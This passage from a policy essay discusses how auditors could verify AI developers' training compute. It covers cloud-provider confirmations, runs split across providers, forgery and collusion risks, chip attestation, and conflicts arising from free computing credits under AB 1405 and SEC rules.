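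Paid bills are probably the best evidence a cloud company can offer, for a reason similar to the bank's. The company loses money if it bills for too few hours, and the developer will complain if it bills for too many. A false bill would also put an error into both companies' accounts. Bills don't provide this check on utilisation, because a developer that reserves chips for months pays for them whether or not it uses them. An auditor should therefore rely less on the cloud company for that figure, and compare it with the training logs and the measured speed of the run.

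Heim and colleagues instead suggested that cloud companies contact the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Their version protects customers' privacy better than this arrangement, but it lets a company that owns 14.7% of a developer decide what counts as suspicious. Under this arrangement, the company must answer every auditor's request, so it doesn't make that decision.

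Under AB 1405, a cloud company that only supplied data would probably not count as an AI auditor, because it would not assess anything itself. It would then not have to register or keep its data for ten years, and the law's whistleblower protection would not cover its engineers. The auditor should therefore keep its own copy of the data. Lawmakers would also need to make cloud companies answer the auditor's questions, and to punish false answers.

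### What a confirmation can miss

Cloud companies have no records of chips that a developer owns. xAI built its own cluster in Memphis, and Google and Meta train in their own data centres. For those developers, the auditor would need evidence from somebody else, such as the electricity supplier or the chip maker. Heim and colleagues suggest a registry of sales and transfers of advanced chips, which the auditor could at least use to find out how many chips to look for. Electricity bills are less precise. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 2,500 missing chips in the example would draw about 3 megawatts out of 38. An auditor might notice a gap of that size at a site with nothing else on it, but could not distinguish 30% utilisation from 35% using the bill.

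A developer can also split a run between cloud companies. If it switches companies every 40 days, each one sees about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, far below California's threshold of 10^26. Heim and colleagues therefore want cloud companies to measure the speed of the computation as well as the total. A run that reaches 10^26 FLOP in 120 days has to average 9.6 × 10^18 operations per second. At 35% utilisation, 30,000 chips perform 1.05 × 10^19, so each company could see that its customer was on course to cross the threshold.

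Speed would not expose a developer that used three cloud companies at once, because each would see only its own share of the computing. An auditor would have to know about all three and add up their confirmations. Financial auditors have the same difficulty with bank accounts that a client doesn't mention. A compute auditor could look for payments to cloud companies in the developer's accounts and ask every large cloud company whether the developer is a customer. It might still miss computing that an investor had provided for free, because there would be no ordinary payment to find.

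Forgery is a long-standing problem with confirmations. In December 2003, Bank of America said that someone had forged a letter confirming that a subsidiary of Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, had €3.95 billion in an account there. The founder of Peregrine Financial, an American futures broker, forged bank statements for nearly twenty years and rented a post office box so that letters meant for the bank would reach him. He was caught in 2012, when his regulator began collecting balances from banks electronically.

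Contacting the cloud company directly guards against forged confirmations, but it doesn't help if the cloud company lies. Heim and colleagues say there are "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when the developer and the cloud company are the same firm or close partners. They suggest spot checks, a whistleblower scheme and possibly limits on the partnerships. An auditor should also give Amazon's confirmation less weight for Anthropic, in which Amazon has a stake, than for a developer in which it has none.

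Chips might eventually provide better evidence. Nvidia's H100 can run code in a sealed area and let the customer prove certain facts about it without revealing the rest. In principle, a developer could use this to prove how much computing a run used without anyone trusting the cloud company. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in real use. People would also have to trust the chip maker instead, which may have a financial interest in the developer. Nvidia, for example, agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the listing.

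### Auditors that rely on free computing

The dependence can also run the other way, when an auditor needs computing power from the companies it checks. An auditor can read logs on an ordinary computer, but it might also want to repeat part of a training run to check the developer's measured speed. Repeating 1% of the run in the example would take 864,000 chip-hours and cost $864,000 at the earlier price of a dollar an hour, more than the whole fee for a basic audit. Even a tenth of that work would cost $86,400, so an offer of free computing credits would be hard to refuse.

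METR has accepted such credits. Suppose a similar evaluator has a yearly income of $10 million in cash and gets another $2 million in credits from one developer. If the credits count as income, the developer supplies 16.7% of the total, which is above the EU's 15% benchmark, rather than nothing. A rule on fee dependence for compute auditors should therefore count credits at the price that other customers pay.

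Under the SEC's business-relationship rule, an auditor may buy computing from a client as an ordinary consumer, which would allow purchases at the normal price. A gift of $2 million in credits would not count as an ordinary purchase. The SEC also disqualifies an auditor if a client has any direct investment in it, which would stop a developer from buying shares in an evaluation start-up and then hiring it.

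Credits from a cloud company with a stake in the developer are harder to classify. The SEC's rule on business relationships covers a client's shareholders only if they have significant influence over it, and Amazon could argue that its non-voting shares in Anthropic give it none. AB 1405's general standard is broader because it does not require the relationship that impairs the auditor's objectivity to be with the developer. An auditor of Anthropic that ran all its tests on free Amazon credits might therefore violate California's standard while complying with the SEC's rule.

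Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and these disclosures should include cloud credits. It would be better still to pay for the auditor's computing from the levy that funds the audit. The auditor could then buy computing from any company, although a developer may refuse to let its code run on a competitor's machines. In that case, the auditor could choose part of the run to repeat on the developer's own cluster and monitor the chips during the rerun.
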